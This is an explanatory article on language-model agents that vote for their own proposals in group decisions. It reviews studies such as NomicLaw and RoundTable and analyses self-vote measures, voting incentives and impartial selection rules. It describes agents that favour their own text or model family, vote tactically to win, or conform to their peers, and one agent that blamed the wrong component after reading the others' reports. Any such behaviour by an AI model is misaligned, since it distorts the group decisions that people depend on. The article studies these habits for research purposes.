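# Self-voting and self-promotion by language-model agents in group decisions

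## How groups of language models propose, discuss and vote

Self-voting, in a group of AI agents, means that an agent votes for its own proposal. It can happen wherever several language models work on one task and have to settle on one answer. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. An agent is a language model with added software. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as an agent once it has a set way of planning, can use tools and keeps a memory from one exchange to the next. In many experiments, the added software is just a standing instruction (the prompt) and a record of the conversation so far.

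Several agents can run on the same model. Kaesberg and colleagues built each of their groups from a single version of Llama 3, a Meta model, and gave the agents different personas, such as a medical expert or a scientist. This is a same-model group, which most papers call "homogeneous". A mixed-model ("heterogeneous") group combines different models. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *NomicLaw*, ran both, with five copies of one model in each same-model group and ten different models in the mixed one. Some groups fall between the two. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, formed groups of nine to twenty-five agents from up to five model families, and every agent had at least one other agent from its own family in its group.

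Groups of language models cost far more to run than a single model. Kaesberg and colleagues justify using them by arguing that picking the right answer out of several is often easier than producing it unaided, just as a multiple-choice exam is easier than an open one. This argument depends on the group being able to pick the right answer.

### One question, four agents

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such decision in detail. The four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all 2025 models. They answered a question from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. They had to work out the distance to a quasar whose light peaks at a wavelength of about 790 nanometres and drops off sharply at shorter wavelengths, using standard figures for the expansion of the universe. The options were 8, 7, 6 and 9 gigaparsecs,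 and the correct answer is 8.

At each step an agent must either submit an answer or vote, with a reason, for one already on the list. The Claude agent first calculated 6 gigaparsecs, then saw answers of about 6.1 and 8.95 on the list, which were too far apart to be explained by rounding. It rechecked the methods, got a figure between 8.0 and 8.5, and submitted a new answer of 8. A new answer cancels the votes already cast and sends the other agents back to the updated list. Three of the four agents eventually chose 8 gigaparsecs, which became the group's decision. The agent with the winning answer then writes the final version, with access to the other answers and the reasons for the votes.

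The case study gives the outcome but not the individual ballots. If the Claude agent voted for its own revised answer, that self-vote would be hard to object to, since the agent had checked its work against the others' and changed its mind.

### Votes and single deciders

Many groups of language models decide without voting. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) reviewed 52 frameworks for multi-agent work in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* and found that most used one of two methods. In the more common method, which they call dictatorial, a single agent decides after hearing from the others. Developers usually appoint this agent in advance as "leader", "judge" or "critic". The other method was plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins, though their category also includes systems that require an absolute majority or unanimity.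 One framework chose the option that scored highest on an external measure of utility, and the rest had no group decision or did not specify one.

Those proportions describe 2024. A year later, *AgentCDM* (2025) still used the same two families, "dictatorial" and voting-based methods, as its baselines. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes majority voting and variants that weight each vote by the agent's stated confidence, but it gives examples without a tally. Single deciders also remain in use. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses a "representative agent" that reads every answer and issues one conclusion.

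A habit of self-voting can appear only where agents first write proposals and then choose among them in a separate step. A decider that has written no proposal has none of its own to favour. Some forms of voting don't meet the condition either. In their own tests, Zhao and colleagues had agents rank the options of multiple-choice exams, which no agent had written. In plain majority voting, as *EMS* (2026) describes it, agents cast no ballot, and the system counts each agent's answer as its vote. Every one of those votes could be called a self-vote, but only because of how the system counts them.

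### What the ballot allows

*RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024) published the full prompts of such a system. In each round, every agent sends a message that all can read, then any agent may make a proposal, and then all of them vote. After ten rounds, the latest group decision stands. On the simpler ballots, an agent may vote for one candidate or answer "None". The candidates are each agent's latest proposal and the decision currently in force, with identical proposals merged. The current decision changes only if exactly one proposal passes. Agents must write out their reasons before naming their choice. The prompt contains no rule about voting for one's own proposal, so an agent may do so.

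If three agents make different proposals and each votes for its own, plurality voting produces a three-way tie and, on a literal reading of the rules, the old decision stands. Under a unanimity rule, one agent that sticks to its own proposal can block all the others. Cho and colleagues found that groups kept the old decision in 93% of rounds under unanimity, compared with 69% under plurality. Their agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and were dividing goods in a simulated market. The study did not measure self-votes, so it is unclear how much of the deadlock came from self-voting. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own share of utility, and disagreement alone could produce the same 93%.

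Other systems make different choices, and each choice changes what a self-vote means.

Voting rules differ most plainly in whether an agent may vote for itself. Kaesberg and colleagues and Hota and Jokinen let agents vote for any agent, including themselves. Del Giudice and colleagues have one game of each kind. In Leader Election, an agent may name any agent as leader, including itself, but in Exclusion, where the group votes on which agent to remove, no agent may name itself. A ban prevents self-votes, but it also forces an agent whose proposal really is the best to vote for a worse one.

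Ballots differ in whether they identify who proposed each solution. The ballot that Kaesberg and colleagues use lists "Solution 1", "Solution 2" and so on without authors, and it leaves out the preceding discussion, so an agent can identify its own solution only by recognising the content or wording. Tian and colleagues ran the same questions twice, once with authors hidden behind labels such as "agent1" and once with the models named. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, made a similar comparison with Llama 3 and found that naming the proposers left accuracy within one standard deviation of the anonymous version. That result doesn't show whether naming changed how often agents voted for themselves, because extra self-votes could leave average accuracy unchanged if they went to right and wrong answers about equally.

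Agents may also see how others have voted. Cho and colleagues reveal the votes after each round, and Hota and Jokinen show every agent all earlier proposals, votes, justifications and running scores. This information can lead an agent to abandon its own proposal for reasons that have little to do with merit. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which component of their own system had caused a failure. When they read one another's self-assessments before voting, the share of unanimous cases rose in all nine pairings of model and benchmark, from a range of 0–39% to 30–79%. One agent reported nothing wrong when it voted alone, but after reading the reports it blamed two components, one of them wrongly. A low rate of self-voting in an open ballot may therefore result from agents conforming to the group.

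Identical proposals make self-votes hard to count. If the system merges them, an agent that votes for its own merged proposal is also voting for another agent's work, and the experimenter has to decide how to score that vote. Tian and colleagues avoid this by refusing duplicate answers. The numbered ballot of Kaesberg and colleagues lists each agent's final answer separately, so two agents with the same answer could vote for each other and record no self-votes, even though each had endorsed the answer it proposed.

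Abstention matters for a similar reason. In RoundTable, an agent that finds no proposal convincing can answer "None". Hota and Jokinen require exactly one vote, so such an agent has to choose a proposal, quite possibly its own. Approval voting lets an agent support as many solutions as it likes. When Kaesberg and colleagues tried it with the smaller Llama 3 model, 59% of discussions ended without a decision, largely because the agents approved of nearly everything. An agent's vote for its own solution carries hardly any information when it also approves of nearly all the others.

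### The self-vote rate

The usual measure is the self-vote rate. Tian and colleagues define it as the share of votes that agents cast for their own answers. Hota and Jokinen divide by rounds instead:

self-vote rate of an agent = rounds in which it votes for its own proposal ÷ all rounds

The two definitions give the same rate when every agent casts one vote in every round, as the rules of NomicLaw require, but they can differ when agents may abstain. An agent that votes for itself four times in ten rounds and abstains twice has a rate of 40% by rounds and 50% by votes. The share of votes is the better measure of preference, since an abstention is not a vote for anybody. From here on, "self-vote rate" means the share of an agent's votes that it casts for itself.

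A self-vote rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of proposals. Random choice among n proposals gives a self-vote rate of 1/n, the chance level, which is 25% with four proposals and 10% with ten. The chance level is only a starting point for comparison, because a careful voter has no reason to choose at random.

### Self-votes and their neighbours

Researchers measure several habits that resemble self-voting, and evidence about one does not carry over automatically to the others.

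An agent promotes itself when it praises its own proposal or ability during the discussion. This is distinct from self-voting, because an agent can praise its own proposal and then vote for a rival's, or vote for itself without having promoted itself. Papers use the terms inconsistently. Hota and Jokinen, for example, write that models "self-promote far less" in mixed groups, but they are reporting the self-vote rate. Experiments that give agents something to gain from winning are better suited to studying self-promotion itself.

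Debate experiments measure an agent's refusal to change its answer. An agent answers, reads the other agents' answers and answers again, usually without a vote. Del Giudice and colleagues cite 2026 work by Choi and colleagues in which debating agents weighted their own previous answers differently from a peer's. The bias shrank in that work when the text no longer marked which agent had given each answer. Refusing to change an answer is close to self-voting but distinct from it. The Claude agent in the quasar example readily gave up its first answer but may still have voted for itself. An agent could also leave its proposal unchanged throughout the discussion and then vote for a better one.

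The last of these habits, self-preference, is a model's tendency to rate its own text above other text of equal quality when it acts as a judge. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents answered questions and scored the answers, including their own. Self-evaluation and visible identity both affected the scores. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the scores that agents gave one another tracked accuracy more closely than the scores they gave themselves. Judging differs from voting because a judge can give every answer a high score, while a voter with one ballot must choose a single proposal. A voter has usually also taken part in the discussion, where other agents' views can influence it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) distinguishes the effect peers can have on an agent's answer from the effect they can have on a judge's rating of an unchanged answer.

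Hota and Jokinen count self-votes directly, as do Tian and colleagues. Agents can also vote for themselves in the Leader Election game, but Del Giudice and colleagues use it to test whether agreement follows the family labels that agents see. Their results therefore concern favouritism towards an agent's own family, not self-voting.

### What a vote adds

The classical argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites in connection with groups of models. If equally able voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, pooling their judgements by majority vote gives the right answer more often than relying on any one of them. For example, if three voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time.

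In a propose-and-vote group, each agent contributes one judgement by writing its proposal. Its vote contributes a second only if it has compared the proposals. Suppose four agents write different proposals and all vote for themselves. Each proposal gets one vote, and the system of Tian and colleagues would break the tie by the order in which the developer listed the agents, so the vote adds nothing. If three agents vote for themselves and the fourth compares the proposals and chooses one of the other three, the fourth agent's vote decides the outcome under plurality.

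A group can reject a correct answer at this stage. On GPQA-Diamond, at least one of the four agents had the correct answer to 95.5% of the questions, but the group's final answer was correct on only 87.4%, so the group passed over an available correct answer on about 8% of the questions. Tian and colleagues do not attribute this loss to self-voting, and in one of their examples an agent's best vote was for itself. The question asked how many of six stars a telescope instrument could detect. The Claude agent correctly answered two, having recognized that the brightest would overwhelm the detector. The other three agents answered three, and the group adopted the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

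## Theory: when a vote for one's own proposal is reasonable

Agents may vote for themselves at a high rate because most of those votes are sound, like the one available to the Claude agent on the six-star question. They may also do so because they are rewarded for winning, or because they prefer their own text regardless of its quality. Knowing how often an unbiased agent would vote for itself helps distinguish these explanations. That rate depends on who is in the group and what its members gain from the vote.

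### The chance level in a same-model group

In a same-model group of n agents, careful voters can have the same average self-vote rate as random ones, 1/n. Suppose four copies of one model each write a proposal, and each copy's vote depends only on the texts on the ballot. Because the copies are identical, they all have the same probability of choosing a given proposal. If one proposal is much better than the rest, that probability might be 70% for the best proposal and 10% for each of the others. The copy that wrote the best proposal has a self-vote rate of 70%, the other three have 10%, and the average is 25%. Any other set of probabilities gives the same average, because the four probabilities add up to 100%.

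Copies of a model are rarely identical by the time they vote. Each has its own working in memory, and some experimenters also give them different personas. An agent that has just calculated a distance of 8 gigaparsecs will probably find a derivation of 8 gigaparsecs convincing, whoever wrote it. If agents' working makes them more likely to vote for the proposals it produced, the average self-vote rate rises above 1/n even if no agent knows which proposal is its own. An average above 1/n therefore shows a link between agents' votes and their own proposals, but self-recognition, earlier reasoning or a reward could cause it.

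The calculation also assumes that every option on the ballot is some agent's new proposal. RoundTable's ballot includes the decision already in force, and votes for that option lower the expected average below 1/n, where n is the number of agents.

### Comparing groups of different sizes

Two simple formulas adjust a self-vote rate, s, for the number of proposals, n:

corrected rate = (s − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

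ratio to chance = s ÷ (1/n)

The corrected rate is 0 when agents vote for themselves at the chance level, 1 when they always do, and negative when they do so less often than chance. If an agent votes for itself automatically in a fraction c of rounds and picks at random from all n proposals in the rest, its self-vote rate is c + (1 − c)/n. Solving for c gives the corrected rate.

The two formulas can rank groups differently, as these invented figures show:

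| | Group of four | Group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-vote rate | 40% | 25% |
| Chance level | 25% | 10% |
| Corrected rate | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Ratio to chance | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The group of four has the higher corrected rate, but the group of ten has the higher ratio. This is partly because the ratio can never exceed n, so it can go higher in a large group. The corrected rate has the same maximum for every group size, so it is the better default for comparing self-voting habits. Still, a paper that reports only one of the two may give a misleading ranking.

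Researchers on social networks use the corrected formula to measure how strongly people prefer friends of their own type. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2010), who take the formula from the sociologist James Coleman, imagine two groups, one with 95% of the population and the other with 5%, that each have 96% of their friendships within the group. The formula gives 0.20 for the large group, whose members mix almost at random, and 0.96 for the small group, whose members hardly mix at all.

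Conflicting rankings also occur in real data. *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (2012) applies Coleman's formula to citations between scientific papers in ten subject classes. One class contained 13% of the papers and received 27% of its own "random" citations (a category in the study's model). For another class, the figures were 2% and 7%. The larger class has the higher corrected rate, 0.17 against 0.05, but the smaller has the higher ratio, 3.5 against about 2.1.

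Correcting for chance doesn't make groups of different sizes fully comparable either. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) tested Coleman's index on networks with a known built-in preference. When the majority and the minority were equally active, the index was too high for the majority and too low for the minority. This distortion may not carry over from friendships to votes, but comparing groups of equal size is safer.

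### Peer support in a mixed-model group

Agents that run on different models may write proposals of very different quality, and the chance level is then a poor guide to any one agent. A fairer benchmark is how often the other agents vote for that agent's proposal:

peer support = votes from other agents for its proposal ÷ all votes that other agents cast

Suppose one agent in a group of four votes for its own proposal 60% of the time, and the others also vote for that proposal 60% of the time. The agent's self-vote rate is 35 percentage points above chance, but it chooses its own proposal no more often than the others choose it. Now suppose a weaker agent votes for itself 25% of the time, which equals chance, while the others vote for it only 5% of the time. The weaker agent's votes look more biased, despite its much lower self-vote rate.

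*Agents-as-Peers* makes the same comparison with scores. It takes the average score an agent gives its own answers and subtracts the average score its peers give them. The paper treats the difference as descriptive, because several causes can produce it. An agent may recognise its own style even with names hidden, or may just like that style. It may also be a lenient judge, which is not a problem when each agent has a single vote.

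Peer support also has a weakness, because rivals that vote for themselves have fewer votes left for others. If four equally good agents each vote for themselves 40% of the time and divide the rest evenly, each receives 20% of its rivals' votes. Its self-vote rate is then 20 points above its peer support but only 15 points above the 25% expected by chance.

The 20 points match the corrected rate of 0.20 for the group of four in the table. If every agent casts one vote per round for one of the n proposals, the group's average gap between self-vote rate and peer support equals the corrected rate. When the average self-vote rate is s, the average peer support is (1 − s)/(n − 1), and subtracting this from s gives the corrected rate. Peer support therefore adds no information to a group average, but it helps distinguish between agents within the group.

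Comparing an agent's self-vote rate with its peer support also depends on the peers being competent. If the other three agents on the six-star question voted for their shared wrong answer, the Claude agent had no peer support even though it was right to vote for itself. Across many questions, a gap between the two measures can mean that the agent overrates itself or that its peers underrate it. Researchers can tell which is happening when the questions have known answers, but not when the agents are voting on proposals for new laws.

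### A voting game in which only winning pays

These benchmarks assume that agents have nothing to gain from winning. Suppose instead that an agent earns 1 if its own proposal wins outright, 1/2 if it ties and 0 if it loses. Each agent has one proposal and one vote, and the proposal with the most votes wins. In Hota and Jokinen's law-making game, the corresponding values are 10, 5 and 0.

If every agent votes for itself, each proposal gets one vote and each agent earns 1/2. If one agent switches its vote to a rival, the rival wins with two votes and the agent's earnings fall to 0. Universal self-voting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its vote while the others keep theirs, and this holds whether or not the agents believe their proposals are good.

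Everyone voting for the same proposal is also an equilibrium in a group of three or more. If all five members of a group vote for B's proposal, agent A gains nothing by switching to its own, because B still has four votes. But A also loses nothing by switching, so this equilibrium is weaker than universal self-voting, where an agent that switches loses half a point.

Whether an agent can gain by voting for a rival depends on who receives the payment for a tie. Suppose that agent A is the last of five to vote, and the other four have cast two votes for B, one for C and one for D. If A votes for itself, B wins and A earns nothing. If A votes for C, then B and C tie, and A earns 1/2 if a tie pays every agent in the group, but nothing if it pays only the agents whose proposals tied.

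If a tie rewards only the tied agents, a self-vote is never worse than any other vote, because it adds one to the agent's own total and nothing to a rival's. If a tie rewards every agent, an agent that cannot win can benefit by creating a tie between others. Hota and Jokinen's description of their scoring fits either rule.

Under this kind of scoring, the group also earns more points from a deadlock than from an outright win. Five agents that all vote for themselves earn 2.5 points in total, whereas an outright win earns the group only 1. An agent that cares about its group's total score would therefore have the same reason to vote for itself as a selfish agent. When rounds repeat and votes are open, an agent may instead vote for a rival in the hope of getting a vote back later.

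The rules of such a game thus encourage a high self-vote rate, so a high rate is weak evidence of a bias in the model. A rate that stays high after the experimenter removes the reward would be more informative.

### When every agent wants the best answer

The calculation changes if all the agents want the group to choose the best proposal, whoever wrote it. Suppose again that everyone votes for itself and the system breaks the tie at random. If A thinks B's proposal is the best, A can switch its vote to B and get the result it wants, a win for B, whereas the same switch loses A half a point in the game above.

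An agent with this aim should vote for the proposal most likely to be right, treating its own proposal as one piece of evidence among several. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each agent is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Agent A answers yes, while B and C answer no. Because the agents are equally accurate, the two no answers outweigh A's yes. The probability that the answer is no is 60%, so A should vote no.

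Now suppose that A is right 80% of the time and the others are still right 60% of the time. The probability that the answer is yes rises to 64%, and A should vote for itself even though it is outnumbered. If B and C know all three accuracy figures, they should vote for A as well. Peer support is used as a benchmark because, when a self-vote rests on evidence that everyone can see, the other agents should reach the same conclusion.

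Models often have evidence that their peers lack, such as a long calculation that never appeared in the discussion. They may also misjudge their own accuracy. An agent that overestimates its accuracy, putting it at 80% for example, can vote for its own proposal without any favouritism and still make the group's answer worse. Overconfidence and favouritism lead to the same vote but need different remedies.

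An agent that wants the best answer to win, and is sure that its own is the best, may still have reason to vote for another. In the five-agent example, suppose A ranks its own proposal first, C's second and B's last. B wins if A votes for itself, but a vote for C forces a tie. A low self-vote rate can therefore result from tactical voting and does not show that agents think little of their own work.

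### Discarding self-votes

The simplest remedy is to let agents vote as they like and leave self-votes out of the count. Suppose agents A and B vote for A's proposal, while C and D each vote for their own. In the full count, A's proposal gets two votes and the other two get one each. Without self-votes, only B's vote for A's proposal remains. A's proposal wins either way, but the second count shows that only one agent backed another agent's work.

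Discarding self-votes can also change the outcome. Suppose A and B vote for A, while C and D vote for B. The full count is a two-two tie, but without A's self-vote, B wins two to one, even though B preferred A's proposal. Discarding that vote loses a sound judgement if A compared the proposals carefully, but loses no information about them if A would have voted for itself whatever the others contained. The ballots are identical in both cases, so no counting rule can treat them differently.

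Discarding self-votes works best when agents habitually favour themselves, and it does the most harm when one agent is much better than the rest and knows it. If every agent votes for itself, discarding self-votes leaves no votes, and the system needs another way to decide.

Discarding self-votes also does not remove the incentive to self-vote when winning is rewarded. A discarded self-vote is in effect an abstention, which is the surest way to avoid helping a rival. In the win-tie-lose game where only those who tie are paid, a self-vote therefore remains at least as good as any other vote. Banning self-votes prevents agents from abstaining this way, but they can still choose which rival to help.

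### Impartial selection

Economists and computer scientists have studied that remaining freedom under the name of impartial selection. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, consider a group that must give a prize to one of its members. Each member nominates somebody else. Members' only selfish interest is in winning, but they also have opinions about who else deserves the prize. A rule is impartial if a member's nomination never affects whether that member wins. Members then have no selfish reason to hide their opinions.

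Plurality voting without self-votes fails this test, because an agent's vote still changes its rivals' totals. Suppose five agents are voting and, before A votes, A has two votes, B and C have one each, and D and E have none. A thinks B's proposal is the best of the other four. A vote for B would create a tie, while a vote for D would make A the outright winner, so if A wants to win, it should vote for D even though it thinks B's proposal is better.

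People do not always use their votes to improve their own chances of winning. *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion* (2022) gives the example of the footballer Robert Lewandowski, who helped his closest rival by voting for Jorginho, Messi and Ronaldo in a contest he could win.

When a vote decides whom to remove, voters have an incentive to avoid being chosen instead of an incentive to win. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) discusses the Athenian practice of voting to expel a citizen. A citizen who feared expulsion had reason to vote for someone already likely to receive many votes, whether or not that person deserved to go. The Exclusion game of Del Giudice and colleagues could create the same incentive.

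#### What an impartial rule has to give up

Holzman and Moulin proved that no impartial rule for choosing a single winner from single nominations can meet two very modest demands: that an agent always wins if all the others nominate it, and that an agent never wins if nobody does. They also proved that an impartial rule must choose the same agent every time if it uses only the vote totals and ignores who voted for whom, so no ordinary count of ballots is impartial.

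One of their impartial rules, majority with default, illustrates the compromise. The designer names a default agent in advance and ignores its vote. In a group of five, any other agent wins if it receives at least three of the four remaining votes, and otherwise the default agent wins. Agents cannot nominate themselves, so those three votes must come from everyone else whose vote counts. An agent's own vote therefore cannot change whether it wins. The drawback is that the default agent can win without any votes.

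Holzman and Moulin's more balanced methods divide the agents into districts, look for a majority winner in each, and let everyone else choose between the district winners. The basic version needs at least seven agents, but many language-model experiments have only four or five.

In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) reached a similar impossibility for ballots on which agents may support any number of others, or nobody. Their argument for a single winner needs only two agents. Suppose agents 1 and 2 vote for each other and the rule selects agent 1. If agent 2 withdraws its vote, impartiality requires that agent 2 still loses, so agent 1 still wins, even though agent 1 now has no votes and agent 2 has one. An impartial rule that doesn't use chance can therefore choose an agent with no support over one with some. They showed that the same problem arises for any fixed number of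 winners smaller than the whole group.

#### Using chance

Alon and colleagues proposed a lottery that does better. A coin toss makes each agent either a voter or a candidate, and the candidate with the most support among the voters wins. No agent can help itself, because voters cannot win and candidates' votes do not count. The agent with the most nominations has a one-in-two chance of being a candidate, and on average half of its supporters are voters. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as that agent.

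*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) raised the guarantee to a half. Its method goes through the agents in random order, keeping a provisional winner. A later agent replaces the provisional winner if it has more nominations from agents earlier in the order, not counting any nomination from the provisional winner. No impartial method can guarantee more than half when agents may abstain. Suppose two agents nominate each other and the rule treats them alike, so each wins with probability one half. If one withdraws its vote, it has the only nomination but still wins only half the time, because an agent's own vote cannot affect its chance of winning under an impartial rule.

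The guarantee improves when every agent must nominate exactly one other, which is closer to most language-model ballots. Fischer and Klimm proved that their method secures at least 7/12 of the highest vote total in this case. According to Cembrano and colleagues, researchers later proved a guarantee of 2/3 for the same method and found another method that guarantees 2105/3147, or about 0.669. No impartial method can guarantee more than 3/4. For example, if the most popular proposal has three votes, a guarantee of 2/3 means the winner has at least two on average.

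These worst-case guarantees are about votes, not the chance of selecting a correct answer. The lottery sometimes passes over popular proposals, so it makes sense only if agents would otherwise vote tactically.

Cembrano and colleagues suggest reducing this loss by using a prediction of the most popular agent from a source outside the vote, such as a language model. Their method puts the predicted agent last in the order, so that all the other nominations come before it. When each agent makes one nomination, a correct prediction guarantees a winner with the highest total, and a wrong one still guarantees half that total.

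#### Several winners, friends and enemies

Another option is to let more than one agent win. Olckers and Walsh, who surveyed the theory, consider flexibility in the number of prizes crucial to designing impartial rules. Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, avoid Holzman and Moulin's impossibility results with a rule called plurality with runners-up. The agents with the most votes win, but if a single leader is ahead by only one vote, a runner-up that voted for the leader wins too. That runner-up could have removed the leader's one-vote lead by voting for somebody else, so the rule gives it the prize either way. A group that needs one answer could use such a rule to draw up a shortlist, but would need another way to choose from it.

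All these results assume that an agent who doesn't win has no selfish interest in who does. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) drops that assumption. Its agents most want to win themselves, but otherwise prefer a friend to win and an enemy to lose. A planner wants to choose a deserving agent, and the agents all know who is deserving. If the planner doesn't know who is friends with whom, no rule can always pick a deserving agent and make honesty each agent's best policy.

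If the planner does know, a lottery based on reports from neutral agents can achieve both, provided that for any two agents there is a third that is neutral towards both. This version could suit mixed-model groups, because a developer knows which model each agent runs on. Suppose agents favour their own model family and are neutral towards all others. The condition then holds if the group contains at least three families. It fails with two, because when two agents come from different families, every other agent shares a family with one of them. Bloch and colleagues still assume that every agent knows which candidates deserve to win, which is a demanding assumption for agents that disagree about facts such as the distance to a quasar.

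## A law-making game: same-model and mixed-model groups

Hota and Jokinen built a law-making game around the win-tie-lose payments described above and counted how often agents voted for their own proposals. They found much lower self-vote rates in mixed-model groups than in same-model groups and concluded that mixing models suppresses self-voting. But the mixed groups also had twice as many members, so even agents voting at random would have chosen their own proposals less often there.

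### How the game works

The game, NomicLaw, is named after Nomic, a 1982 game in which players rewrite the rules as they play. Each run starts with one of four legal dilemmas about AI: "Self-Driving Collision", "Patterned Discrimination", "Social Graph Scanning" or "AI-Created Symphony". In each of the run's five rounds, every agent independently proposes a new legal rule, argues for it, and then votes for exactly one proposal, possibly its own, giving a brief reason. A win earns 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote earns 5. Agents remember the earlier rounds of a run but start each new run with an empty memory. Points are their only incentive, because they have no personas or political views to defend.

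The ten models are open, meaning anyone can download and run them. They are Google's Gemma2 and Gemma3, Meta's Llama2 and Llama3, Alibaba's Qwen3, IBM's Granite3.3, DeepSeek-R1, and three versions of Microsoft's Phi4. All date from 2025 or earlier (Llama2 is from 2023), so the rates below may not hold for current models.

In the same-model condition, five copies of one model played each dilemma once, for a total of 20 rounds and 100 votes per model. In the mixed condition, all ten models played each dilemma together six times, for a total of 120 rounds and 120 votes per model. The chance level is 20% in the same-model groups and 10% in the mixed groups.

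### Self-vote rates

In the mixed groups, Gemma3 had the lowest self-vote rate, at 3% (about four of 120 rounds), and Llama3 had the highest, at 44% (about 53 rounds). Most of the other models were between 15% and 33%. This is the best-controlled comparison in the study, because the ten models sat in the same groups, read the same proposals and played for the same points.

In the same-model groups, Llama2 voted for itself 87% of the time, Qwen3 74% and Gemma2 55%. The paper's text doesn't give exact mixed-group rates for these three models, but none can have exceeded Llama3's 44%, so all three voted for themselves less often in mixed groups. Llama2's rate fell by at least 43 percentage points. The same-model rates for the other seven models appear only in a chart.

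The averages hide a lot of variation. Gemma2's same-model rate averages 55%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 46 points. The maximum possible at that average is about 50 points, which would require every agent to vote for itself either always or never. Most Gemma2 agents must therefore have been close to one of those extremes over a five-round run. Llama2's standard deviation, 30 points, is also close to the maximum for its average. Qwen3's is only 12 points, so its agents were more alike.

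Hota and Jokinen report a standard deviation of zero for Llama3's mixed-group rate of 44%, which looks like an error. Their other standard deviations are consistent with variation between five-round runs. An agent's rate in a five-round run can only be a multiple of 20%, so the rate must vary between runs to average 44%.

### Adjusting for group size

The two formulas for chance, the corrected rate and the ratio to chance, lead to different conclusions here:

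| | Self-vote rate | Corrected rate | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same-model groups of five** | | | |
| Llama2 | 87% | 0.84 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3 | 74% | 0.68 | 3.70 |
| Gemma2 | 55% | 0.44 | 2.75 |
| **Mixed groups of ten** | | | |
| Llama3 (highest) | 44% | 0.38 | 4.40 |
| Top of the range for most models | 33% | 0.26 | 3.30 |
| Bottom of the range for most models | 15% | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| Gemma3 (lowest) | 3% | −0.08 | 0.30 |

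Llama3's ratio in a mixed group is level with Llama2's among its own copies, and the ratios for the two conditions overlap a lot. But all three same-model corrected rates are above the highest mixed-group rate, and Llama2's is more than twice as high. The ratio is the worse guide here because Llama2's is already close to 5, the maximum for its group size.

Another way to separate the effects is to predict each model's self-vote rate in a group of ten if only the number of proposals had changed. The prediction depends on how agents choose. If they vote for themselves automatically some of the time and otherwise pick a proposal at random, which is the assumption behind the corrected rate, Llama2's rate would fall only from 87% to 85%, Qwen3's from 74% to 71%, and Gemma2's from 55% to 49%.

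Alternatively, suppose the agent chooses as if by raffle, with one ticket for each rival proposal and k tickets for its own. Its self-vote rate in a group of n is then k ÷ (k + n − 1). Llama2's rate of 87% in a group of five implies about 27 tickets for its own proposal. Facing nine rivals instead of four, with the same 27 tickets, would lower its rate to 75%. Qwen3 would drop to 56% and Gemma2 to 35%.

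No model went above 44% in the mixed groups, so Llama2 and Qwen3 fell further than either calculation predicts. Having more proposals to choose from doesn't explain their drop, though it might explain Gemma2's drop, because the raffle prediction of 35% is well within the range of the mixed-group rates.

Group size can also affect agents independently of the number of options. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated populations in which every agent behaved like the same model. Agents met in pairs, each chose one of two words, and both gained points if their words matched. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". The result shows that groups of five and ten can behave differently even when they run on the same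 model. It doesn't indicate whether a larger group would raise or lower self-voting, because these agents made no proposals and cast no votes.

Hota and Jokinen could have avoided the problem by running mixed groups of five, drawn from their ten models, or same-model groups of ten.

### No test between the conditions

Hota and Jokinen call the shift between conditions "statistically significant" in their introduction, but they report no test comparing the two. They restrict formal tests to the mixed groups because, they say, same-model sessions merely duplicate one model across agents, and those tests are about which models win. They call their same-model results descriptive.

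Their caution about the same-model groups is sensible. Llama2's 100 votes come from only four runs, and five copies that read the same record are unlikely to vote independently, so one unusual run could move the average by many points.

Every model played in both conditions, so one could still run a simple test by counting how many of the ten had a higher corrected rate among their own copies than in the mixed group. If mixing made no difference and the models behaved independently, all ten rates would shift in the same direction only about 0.2% of the time. Independence is doubtful because the models responded to each other in the mixed groups, but this test would be better evidence than three high figures picked out of ten.

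### Why mixing might lower the rate

Even if the drop is real and group size explains only part of it, agents could be just as biased in mixed groups as in same-model ones.

Five copies of one model may propose nearly the same rule. If an agent sees no difference in quality between the proposals, a very slight preference for its own text would be enough to produce a high self-vote rate. These votes would do little harm, since the group would end up with much the same law whichever proposal won. In a mixed group, the proposals probably differ more, and a clear difference in quality could outweigh the same slight preference.

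Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that they did not check whether agents wrote distinct proposals or reworded the same one. They did have language models assign each proposal one of ten legal themes, such as fairness, legality or harm. Fairness often accounted for more than 70% of proposals in same-model groups, compared with roughly 40–60% in mixed groups. This fits the idea that copies of a model write similar rules, but the evidence is weak because very different rules can appeal to fairness.

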